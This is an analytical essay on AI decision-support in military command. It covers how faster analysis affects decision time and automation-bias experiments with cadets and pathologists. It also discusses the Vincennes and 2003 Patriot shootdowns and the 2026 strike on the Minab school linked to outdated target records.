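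More output makes the problem worse. The U.S. Department of War reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, far more than anyone could read. The department also rated the software about as accurate as people. This doesn't necessarily contradict Claude, because people's plans often fail too. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and only 48 per cent of these were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the plans from the best tools were viable.

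The third experiment was a simulation in which organisers added the weather by hand, so the best tools might do worse in the field. Even if 97 per cent of plans were workable, a list of ten would include at least one unworkable plan about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰), if errors were independent. Still, the tools saved some 18 minutes, enough to check several plans properly. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant, hoped such tools would free up time for "the human aspects of warfare".

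In MASH, a follow-up experiment in May 2026, at least one crew instead used all the time it saved to complete more taskings, which are assignments of forces to jobs. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the software, they completed five or six in the same time, or about one every ten minutes. This is one officer's account, and Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported in July that analysis of the data was still under way.

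During the war with Iran, aircrews used some of the time saved by faster analysis to protect themselves earlier. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reported that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited an AI tool with saving "a lot of aircraft". According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Conley said AI had cut the time for threat intelligence to reach cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. At 480 kilometres an hour, an aircraft flies 200 kilometres in 25 minutes, so it could be well inside the range of an air-defence battery before the slower warning arrived. Turning away because of a false warning wastes some fuel, so crews had little reason to spend the saved minutes deliberating.

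Workload probably explains what happened to Sochia's hour, since a team with a queue of taskings tends to start on the next one. It also matters how vulnerable the forces are. Bombers on a runway are safer if they leave early, whereas a submarine that the enemy can't find loses little by waiting. If doctrine sends bombers up at the first alarm, faster detection means earlier take-offs, but if it requires confirmation by a second sensor, officers can use the extra time to check. Even a commander with safe forces and no backlog may hurry for fear that the opponent's staff is faster.

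### A thousand targets in a day

The US campaign against Iran had a thousand or more targets on its first day, and that pace of strikes limits the time for review. A thousand targets in a day is one every 1.44 minutes. If 20 reviewers worked in parallel all day, each could spend 28.8 minutes per target. Keeping 20 seats filled around the clock would take 60 people on eight-hour shifts.

These figures do not measure how long reviewers spent on each target in Iran. The 20 reviewers are hypothetical, and planners had prepared many of the targets long before the war, so some of the review could have taken place months earlier. Targets also don't arrive at even intervals. If half of them came up in the same three hours, the 20 reviewers would have an average of 7.2 minutes for each. If each target needed three reviews in turn, by an intelligence analyst, a weapons specialist and a lawyer from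 the 20, each review would get an average of 9.6 minutes over the full day. Reviewers may also use less time than they have. To establish how they used it, investigators would need records of when each reviewer opened a file, what they looked at and how often they changed or rejected the proposal.

When the number of strikes grows faster than the number of reviewers, reviewers have less time for each target. At 100 targets a day, the same 20 reviewers would have 288 minutes for each, and a tenfold increase in targets would cut that by nine-tenths. According to The Washington Institute, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had shortened processes from hours or days to seconds. That could leave reviewers with more time or less, depending on how many targets commanders add.

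### The case that AI buys time

General Anthony Cotton, when in charge of US nuclear forces, argued that AI could give leaders more "decision space" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*). Arms control advocates make a similar case. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that accurate tools could present relevant information sooner, leaving more time to decide. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, examined how AI would affect speed, perception and groupthink in a US crisis meeting. Homeland Security Digital Library's summary of their work, *AI’s Role in National Security Crisis Decisionmaking*, describes faster analysis as a possible way to save time and make decisions better informed.

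The argument is that software can give leaders more time to decide by detecting signs of an attack earlier and by shortening the checks that follow. General Glen VanHerck, then head of US Northern Command, emphasized earlier detection most. After an exercise in July 2021, he said AI gave "days of advanced warning" because software could review within minutes satellite images that analysts might previously never have looked at, according to The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence*. He also told Breaking Defense that earlier and better options could help avoid a war. With several extra days, a government could send an envoy, move supplies out of reach or ask the other side what it is doing.

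The exercise only partly supports this. Its scenario involved a threat to supply routes such as the Panama Canal. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) reported that the commander's decision cycle fell from days to minutes "in some instances". Both claims came from the general whose command ran the exercise. An exercise planned around a threat also provides little evidence of how many false alarms the software would raise in an ordinary month.

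Earlier signs also tend to be more ambiguous, so some of the extra days will go on working out what they mean. According to the summary of Chivvis and Kavanagh's work, the volume of AI output may also raise more questions than it answers. In the invented build-up, two more days of confirmation would use up half of the four days saved on sensing, but the leader would still have more time than before.

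Conley's account is better evidence that quicker processing can save lives, because it comes from a real war. But the crews faced a fairly simple choice with an obvious safe option, which was to turn the aircraft around. A president deciding whether an army is bluffing has no comparable option, and data that arrive in two seconds won't necessarily shorten the debate about what they mean.

### When the opponent speeds up too

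Critics reply that a rival can erase the gain by getting faster too. Suppose software in the imagined crisis saves the leader 39 minutes of analysis, but the other state's planning software lets its launchers fire after five hours instead of six. *L* falls by 60 minutes, and decision time drops from 60 minutes to 39. Without the faster analysis, the leader would have no time to decide. Each state therefore has a reason to buy faster software whatever the other does, and both can end up with less time than when they started.

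Higgins thinks AI could give leaders more time, but also warns that decision timelines could shrink as states rush to automate their responses. Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, describes much the same process with more enthusiasm in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026). Annett writes that decision-based AI can speed up commitment in ways that narrow an opponent's choices and "compress opportunities for political intervention". That could be an advantage in a war, but in a crisis the missed intervention might have been the one that prevented war. Annett does recommend judging these systems partly by how well they control escalation.

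Armed forces intend to compete on speed. Henley opens the official account of MASH by asserting that US forces "must make decisions faster than any adversary". Scharre (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, approves of the Pentagon's focus on speed but thinks the processes for ensuring that AI works should catch up.

It is much less clear that rivals' gains from faster analysis have already cancelled each other out. The Air Force's published DASH results compare crews with and without AI tools, but do not show what happens when an opponent has similar tools. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concluded that human decision-making remains central to managing crises, and that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely only once fighting has begun. If that is right, competition in speed is more dangerous during a war than in the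 week of threats before it, although people who fear a war may start behaving as if it had begun.

A rival can't cancel all the decision time gained from faster analysis just by planning its attack faster. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, however quickly the attack was planned. To shorten that time, the rival would have to move submarines closer or use different weapons, and a satellite might detect either change.

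### Physical limits and chosen deadlines

AI could, in principle, eliminate the hours an image spends in a queue, but it can't change how long a missile takes to fly or how soon it comes into a radar's view. The president's seven minutes to decide depend on both processing delays and these physical limits. They also depend on a policy choice, because Blair's timetable assumes the United States wants to fire its land-based missiles before Russian warheads can destroy them.

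The policy of firing on warning dates from the Cold War. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a 1968 history of Strategic Air Command called "a fire on warning doctrine" the "best military answer" to possible Soviet submarine attacks on missile sites. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) said at the start of a hearing that launching the missiles before impact leaves "no time for debate".

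A president could instead decide to wait. In Blair's timetable, US submarines begin firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first warheads have landed, so they don't need to launch before the attack arrives. The Congressional Research Service points out that submarine missiles might survive and that bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, notes that a president can always keep gathering information. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* defends the prompt-launch missiles on similar grounds, arguing that being able to launch within minutes does not mean they are on the verge of launching.

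If the United States waits and the attack is real, it could lose many of its land-based missiles, and a strike on Washington might kill the president or cut the links to the surviving forces. The Institute for Defense Analyses accepts that holding back could sometimes leave the country in a worse position. Defenders of prompt launch also think having the option helps deter an attack. But if the alarm were false, waiting half an hour would reveal it, because no warheads would arrive. A perfect classifier would add three minutes to Blair's time budget, while a firm decision not to launch land-based missiles on warning would remove the seven-minute deadline for everyone except those trying to protect the bombers and the president.

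Some deadlines exist mainly because people believe in them. A forecast of a 12 per cent chance of attack within 72 hours can make the third day feel like a limit, even though nothing has to happen then. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights a single building on the screen. The fuel limit is real, but it only determines when the aircraft must turn back, and the commander can send them home without bombing anything.

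## Automation bias and algorithm aversion in experiments and accidents

When software highlights a building as a suggested target and an aircraft has only a few minutes of fuel left, the commander can check the suggestion or simply act on it. The choice depends partly on past experience with the software. If it has been right for months, checking seems like a waste of time. If it was badly wrong last week, the commander may ignore it even when it is right. Psychologists have studied both reactions for about three decades, mostly in students, pilots and doctors, and only recently in soldiers.

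### Why good advice weakens checking

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s from work on aviation. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) quotes their description of automated advice as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people stop looking for information themselves. In an early laboratory experiment, Skitka, Mosier and a colleague asked people to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Those with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong instructions even when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it.

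Errors of omission, such as missed events, result from reduced monitoring. When software reliably raises alerts, a watch officer has less reason to scan the images and may treat the lack of an alert as proof that nothing is there. Errors of commission happen when people don't look at contrary evidence or give it too little weight.

Some reduction in checking is sensible. If an alert takes two minutes to check and one alert in 1,000 is wrong, an officer spends more than 33 hours, on average, to find each error. That time is worth spending if the error could start a war. Reduced checking becomes a bias only when it goes further than the software's accuracy and the stakes justify.

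Software's errors can be harder to catch when they are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied, probably because people get little practice spotting rare errors. An officer who received 20 alerts a night from the software in the example would see one error about every 50 nights.

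The share of alerts that mislead the officer is the software's error rate times the proportion of errors the officer misses. Suppose 10 per cent of alerts are wrong and the officer catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 2 per cent of alerts mislead the officer. An improved version is wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the officer relaxes and catches only 40 per cent of the errors. Now 3 per cent of alerts mislead the officer, so the team does worse with the better software. If a later version is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the team does better than it did at the start even if the officer catches only a tenth of the errors, because 0.9 per cent of alerts mislead the officer.

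That gain could disappear in a crisis. An opponent who puts out decoys or moves forces in unfamiliar ways might push the error rate back up to 10 per cent. If the officer still checks as lightly as during the quiet months before it, 9 per cent of alerts will mislead someone, more than four times as many as with the original software.

In experiments on algorithm aversion published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. At the imagined missile base, one mistaken alert about fuel trucks might lead officers to dismiss the next alert, even if it was about launchers.

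### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested for both tendencies in about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They began with five untimed practice rounds, in which they learned whether each answer was right.

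Participants then completed ten more rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at each aircraft. The later, harder pictures completely hid one of the identifying features. After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers described the adviser as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". They randomly varied the type of adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct.

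Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn used regression to estimate what affected switching, allowing for differences between countries and for each person giving ten answers. With AI advice, a harder picture raised the switching rate by 3.5 percentage points, and a description of extensive testing raised it by 1.7 points. Each practice round a participant had got right lowered it by 1.1 points. With almost 40,000 answers, even effects this small can be clearly distinguished from chance, but the model explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in who switched and when.

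The best-known result concerns knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index. They estimated that people changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

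The fall at the top is less certain than those figures suggest. In their model, the part of the log-odds of switching that depends on AI background is:

1.289*B* − 1.547*B*²

Starting from 20 per cent at *B* = 0, the formula rises to a maximum of about 25 per cent at *B* = 0.42, then falls to 16 per cent at *B* = 1. The highest actual score was 0.86, where it gives about 19 per cent. The best-informed people therefore seem to have switched about as often as the least informed.

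They may have switched for better reasons, though. Horowitz and Kahn also compared helpful switches, from a wrong answer to a right one, with harmful ones. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of helpful switches rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. This is better evidence of good judgement than the curve, because the rate of switching alone does not show whether people followed the right advice.

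### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of tasks and the comparison group in 23 per cent. Elsewhere the paper gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent without explaining the discrepancy, though the ratio between the groups is similar.

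People can change an answer on advice without being biased. Switching from a wrong answer to a right one is how advice is meant to be used, and even switching to a wrong answer can be reasonable if the adviser seemed more reliable than their own judgement. In the practice rounds, the public got 52 per cent right, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77 per cent.

That gap in skill could produce different switching rates without any difference in attitudes to machines. Let *a* be a person's accuracy and *r* the adviser's, and assume that their errors are independent and that friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common. When the two disagree, the probability that the person is right is:

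*a*(1 − *r*) / [*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*]

If an adviser that is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees with someone's answer, the chance that the person's answer is right is 32 per cent if they have the public's average accuracy and 59 per cent if they have the cadets'. Someone with the public's accuracy should therefore switch to the adviser's answer, while someone with the cadets' accuracy should keep their own.

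To isolate automation bias better, the researchers examined the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 such rounds (3.9 per cent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These totals include rounds with correct advice, where this error was impossible. The researchers then ran a logistic regression on only the rounds with wrong advice, controlling for practice accuracy, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The predicted error rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

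The regression coefficient for being a cadet was −0.937, with a standard error of 0.371, so a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times those of a similar member of the public (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.19 to 0.81). The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the cadets made so few errors. The control for skill is also rough, because someone who can identify 77 per cent of aircraft could easily score 60 or 100 per cent in five practice rounds.

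Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making may explain the result, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. AI background had no significant effect in their regression, which gives the idea little direct support. The cadets also differed from the public in that they came from one country's military academy, volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and took the survey three years later, when chatbots were familiar. Consistent with the training explanation, however, cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while the description made little difference to the public (11.7 against 11.4 per cent).

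The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. But the underlying counts look wrong. Each of the 702 members of the public had five easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, so about 1,580 easier rounds should have included it. The paper's total is 1,592, almost exactly that number, even though it says it kept only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. Someone who identified an aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and left it unchanged therefore seems to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. A fair measure would use only rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

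The same mistake would not undermine the cadets' lower rate of automation bias. Wrong advice can only spoil an initially correct answer, and the public probably gave fewer of these than the cadets. Calculating the rates from only these answers would likely widen the gap between the groups.

### From a survey to a command post

The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. Participants worked alone and chose between two answers. The experiments could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to act on something the adviser had missed. The advice was also right only about half the time, and participants had no opportunity to get used to a good aid. The experiments therefore measure how readily people accept advice from an unfamiliar source. They provide little evidence about the complacency that might develop after six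 months with software that is almost always right.

Wartime conditions could make officers either more or less likely to accept software's suggestions than participants in experiments. A tired officer whose superior is waiting for an answer may accept a suggestion more readily than a cadet in an experiment. But an officer also has colleagues who may object, and can often ask for another image.

There is little direct evidence on serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite a survey of US cadets by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, and a later experiment by Lushenko on trust in AI within the US military. They report that some military samples trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". These findings concern attitudes, and people who favour careful oversight in a questionnaire may still approve a bad target when tired. The US Air Force's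 planning experiments used working crews, but their published results cover the speed and viability of plans, not how often a crew accepted a bad one. Kahn and colleagues call theirs the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. If they are right, there is no error rate for serving officers or intelligence analysts to compare with the cadets' 8.3 per cent.

### Image experts under time pressure

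Pathologists are a useful comparison for imagery analysts because both are trained to find small signs in large pictures. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts worked alone first, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI program's estimates. They had a time limit for half of the images.

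The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall and reduced the harm done by hurrying. But in about 7 per cent of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a faulty one from the AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. They also cite a review which found that faulty decision aids raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 per cent. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would be wrong 20 per cent of the time without an aid would be wrong about 25 per cent of the time with a faulty one.

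Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent. It did make the experts rely more on the AI, and when they went wrong they ended up further from the truth. Researchers often measure such reliance as the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an expert correctly estimates the share of tumour cells at 40 per cent, and the AI's estimate is 60 per cent. Changing the answer to 46 gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.3, and changing it to 54 gives the advice a weight of 0.7. Each change produces one error, but the second error is more than twice as large.

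An intelligence analyst estimating a probability could shift toward the software's estimate in the same way. If the analyst puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent and the software gives 40, a compromise at 25 may look prudent. That is reasonable if the software used evidence the analyst has not seen, but if both estimates rest only on the same photograph of the launchers, the compromise counts that photograph twice.

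The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of time pressure on how often reversals occurred. The 28 experts each made ten assisted estimates under time pressure, for a total of 280. If 7 per cent of those were reversals, there were about 20, and a rise to 9 per cent would have added only five or six. Rosbach and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier findings, with people short of time depending more on automation in a 2008 study and less in a 2022 study. This may be because advice can take time to read, so hurried people sometimes skip it.

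Experts with more years in the profession relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident when working alone. Those who expressed more confidence while using the AI relied on it more. A commander who hears that an analyst is "highly confident" should therefore ask whether the analyst reached that view before or after seeing the software's answer.

### What the Vincennes crew saw

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with Iran's military. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

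Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew overrode a correct identification by Aegis, the ship's combat system. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), does not support that account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The system tracked the aircraft accurately, but the crew had to identify it.

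| | What crew members reported or remembered | What the ship's data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude in the last minute | Falling, to about 7,800 feet | Rising, from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Identification code | Military code 1100, plus a civilian-type code | Only the civilian-type code, 6760 |
| Type of aircraft | F-14 fighter | No automatic identification |

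The mistake began with a reading from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and receives a coded reply. A crew member had labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor's IFF display then briefly showed code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators concluded that the supervisor had left the equipment aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another crew member put that label on one of the large screens.

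Crew members then began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only on small displays at individual consoles, including that of the captain's adviser on air defence. The adviser passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the display, and later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them." Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously fit new data to the story they expect. The ship was turning so sharply that books and equipment fell off the desks, and the crew had plenty of reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the holiday weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft was not answering radio warnings.

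One officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, had judged the aircraft no threat. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, since no sensor had ruled out an F-14 and even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that distance. All three defended Rogers's decision and belonged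 to the armed forces whose conduct was in question. Crowe is right that the data did not prove the aircraft was an airliner, but a steady climb at ordinary airliner speed, with only a civilian-type code, fits an airliner much better than a fighter on an attack run.

Calling the shootdown algorithm aversion stretches the term, because nobody seems to have decided that Aegis was unreliable. The supervisor trusted one machine reading too much, and others then believed what a colleague said over a number on a small display. Accurate data that could have saved 290 people still went unused, as one would fear if the crew had distrusted the system.

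The crew's errors also shaped Washington's first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been outside its normal air corridor and diving at an altitude of 7,000 to 9,000 feet. The inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor. One crew member's figure of 7,800 feet was actually the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the wreckage fell towards the sea.

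### The Patriot losses of 2003

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, American crews killed allied and American airmen because they trusted classifications made by Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery fired and killed both of the Tornado's crew members.

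Britain's Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the aircraft came to be labelled an anti-radiation missile. The software's criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's IFF query, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without warning the pilot and navigator. The battery's crew had little information about other aircraft in the area because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

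The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained such crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile aimed at them, and the crew followed the rules of engagement. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an individual officer's bias from an organisation's. If an organisation's procedures require people to trust software more than they should, the organisation is at fault, even if the individual officer shows no bias.

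A second Patriot battery shot down a US fighter in April, killing its pilot. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the batteries had only nine enemy missiles to engage, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The two wrongful shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but nearly one in five of the batteries' 11 engagements. Enemy missiles were so rare that even a low error rate made a large share of engagements wrong, as in missile warning. The board recommended giving operators more control.

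John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for CNAS (2017) that the human aspects of automation "are often the most difficult to resolve". A general instruction to trust the system would have helped the crew of the Vincennes but made matters worse in Kuwait, and an instruction to doubt it would have had the opposite effects.

It is more useful to ask whether the machine's output is a measurement or an interpretation. The altitude displayed on the Vincennes was a measurement, which the crew could have confirmed by watching it for a few seconds. The label "anti-radiation missile" was an interpretation based on criteria written for other circumstances. The labels in a target database are also interpretations, and they can go out of date, as seems to have happened with the school in Minab.

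Trust in an automated system should also rest on a record of how it performs in relevant conditions. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer controls the aircraft more safely than they can. The navy has launched these aircraft many thousands of times under much the same conditions, and it knows within seconds whether each launch worked. The Patriot crews of 2003 had no such record of how their software behaved when thousands of friendly aircraft were flying home past their radars.

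## The strike on the school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US target records still listed the building as part of a naval base. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so public information comes mainly from anonymous officials, satellite images and investigators outside the US government.

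### A building that changed use

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. According to The New York Times (2026), a fence separating the building from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also show that nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. Someone painted the walls blue and pink. The school's exact opening date is unclear.

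The school had run a public website for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it also appeared in a scan of Iranian business listings.

The IRGC's navy still used other buildings on the same block. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command testified in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The fence and separate entrances suggest that the school was next to the base rather than on it. But someone who already believed the whole block was military could easily have missed the boundary when glancing at an overhead image.

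### The analyst's note

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, says the analyst recorded them in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

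The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees MIDB, passed Central Command a record in which the building was still coded as a military target. Officers there used the old data to create coordinates for the strike. In March, investigators did not yet know whether the DIA had newer information that never reached Central Command. The Iranian navy had been a fairly low priority for the agency, which had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles.

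Intelligence officers are supposed to check old target records against newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Decoder reports that the imagery behind this strike was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. By then the fence was already up and an analyst had been able to see that the site had changed, so the age of the imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake. Albergotti points out that reviewers who did not compare newer images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the military label.

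### Selection and approval

The base in Minab would have been a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance. According to Albergotti, such a site usually goes on the long-standing target list, which military lawyers examine, and reviewers look at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this for the Minab target.

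Commanders can also request "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has publicly established whether Central Command requested it.

In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported for CNN that critical databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

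Maven's recommendations for the first day included the site, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

### The morning of the strike

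US officials said the first strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. Witnesses and local media put the attack later still. A teacher who survived said it happened at about 11.16, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties in war.

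Staff had begun sending the children home because of the war. Many parents said the strike came no more than 30 minutes after the first notice that the school was closing. Some parents died when they came to collect their children. The teacher described two missiles less than a minute apart, and a UN fact-finding mission also concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school. A spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three. Satellite images showed signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres through the school and the neighbouring buildings.

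Casualty figures vary, partly because early reports came out before rescuers had identified many of the bodies.

| Source | Deaths | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | People identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under |
| UN fact-finding mission, September 2026 | 157 | 123 children |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus |
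| Iranian state media | 168 or 182 | Some reports give 168 as the total, while Cohen cites 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iranian officials, in Stewart and Ali | More than 175 | Children and teachers |

The prosecutor said the death toll was 156, replacing the earlier total of 168. Airwars has the strongest evidence because it found names for everyone in its minimum count, so the best current figure is about 157. The school had separate floors for boys and girls, although many reports call it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

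### An inquiry without a published report

The US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, an official told the Associated Press (2026). Cohen reports that within a week the military had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence.

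The reason is disputed. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, had replaced the third stage. Another source said the investigation and the third stage could have happened at the same time. CNN's sources also suspected that leaders wanted to avoid an embarrassment like the one in 2025. That year, a DIA assessment undercut President Donald Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

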